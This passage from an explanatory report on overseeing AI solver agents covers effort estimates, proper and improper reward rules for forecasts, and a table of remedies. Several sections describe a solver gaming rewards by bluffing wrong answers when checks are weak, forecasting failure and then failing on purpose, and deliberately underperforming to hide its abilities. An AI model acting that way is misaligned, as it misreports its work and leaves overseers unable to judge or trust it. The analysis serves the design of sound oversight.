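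Someone who isn't doing the work may judge the uncertainty of an estimate better. Software developers who could see how accurate their past estimates had been were still strongly overconfident about their own tasks. Other developers with the same information were much more realistic. The developers who had to do the work seem to have relied on their ideas about how to do it, while the others had little information besides the past estimates and their accuracy.

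Outsiders are not reliably better at predicting the time itself. On average, students finished an assignment 1.3 days later than they had predicted, but their predictions for another student were 1.7 days too pessimistic. An overseer might therefore let the solver estimate the work and ask someone else how far to trust the estimate. But the outsider needs the record. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, separate agents forecast each attempt without one, and their forecasts were far too high.

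### Rewarding "I could not do this"

A solver can save the overseer much of this trouble by reporting honestly that it failed or expects to fail. Whether it does so depends partly on how the overseer rewards it. A rule for rewarding forecasts is proper if stating the true probability earns the highest average reward.

The squared rule from Hathidara's training, 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated probability and Y the outcome, is proper, but the similar rule 1 − |c − Y| is not. Under the second rule, a solver with a 70% chance of success earns 0.58 on average if it states 70% and 0.70 if it states 100%, so it has an incentive to exaggerate. Hathidara also compared six rewards, including the improper one, in training on recorded shopping tasks. All six produced AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 when training rewarded only the task. But AUROC doesn't measure calibration, so these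 results don't show that an improper rule is harmless.

A simpler scheme pays 1 for a right answer, 0 for an admission of failure and −3 for a wrong answer. A solver should then submit an answer only if it is more than 75% sure. This depends on catching wrong answers. If the overseer mistakes 80% of them for right ones, even an answer that the solver knows is wrong earns

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−3) = 0.2

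on average, so bluffing pays better than admitting failure.

Rewarding accurate forecasts creates another problem, because a solver can forecast failure and then fail on purpose. Under the squared rule, this earns the maximum of 1 every time. A reward for success works against it. If success also pays 1, a solver with probability p of success that tries and forecasts honestly earns

1 − p(1 − p) + p = 1 + p²

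on average, which is p² more than it earns by giving up. Hathidara's live training gave success and forecasts equal weight in this way, and the agents' success rate didn't fall.

For hard subtasks, however, p² is tiny. With p = 10%, trying is worth only 0.01 more than giving up, so even a small penalty for long answers could make giving up the better option. The solver would then forecast 0% and fail every time. Its forecasts would be perfectly accurate, and the overseer couldn't tell it apart from a solver that was unable to do the work.

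Rewarding success more would help if a solver fails only to save effort. It might not help if the solver has other reasons to fail, such as hiding what it can do. Prover-estimator debate removes the advantage of making claims nobody can settle, but it doesn't show whether a debater could have settled a particular claim.

The overseer could give the same subtask to a different solver. If that solver succeeds, the subtask was possible, but the first solver may have been weaker. If it also fails, both may lack the ability or both may be deliberately underperforming, a particular concern with copies of one model. The overseer could also mix in subtasks that the solver has done before. A sudden failure on one of those would be suspicious, as long as the solver couldn't recognise them as tests. But they would have to be about as hard as the real subtask, whose difficulty the overseer doesn't know.

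The remedies do most for subtasks that take a long time and least for those whose answers nobody can check:

| Remedy | Takes a lot of effort | Beyond the solver's ability | Answer is hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling the limit | Costs less than four times the necessary effort if the time needed is fixed | Wastes effort until the overseer sets a final limit | A wrong answer ends the process too early |
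| Luby's restarts | Help when some attempts are much luckier than others | No help if every attempt fails | A wrong answer ends the process too early |
| Weitzman's rule | Puts the options with the best chance per hour first | Moves on to another option, if there is one | The overseer can't tell which option worked |
| Splitting after failure | Splits only the parts that need it | Helps if the solver can do the smaller parts | Doesn't split work that only looks finished |
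| Extrapolation, group estimates and observers | Help when the work resembles earlier work | Help if someone has recorded similar failures | Past results may themselves be wrong |
| Rewarding admissions | Lets the solver report that it ran out of time | Lets the solver decline, but may also reward not trying | Bluffing can pay better than honesty |
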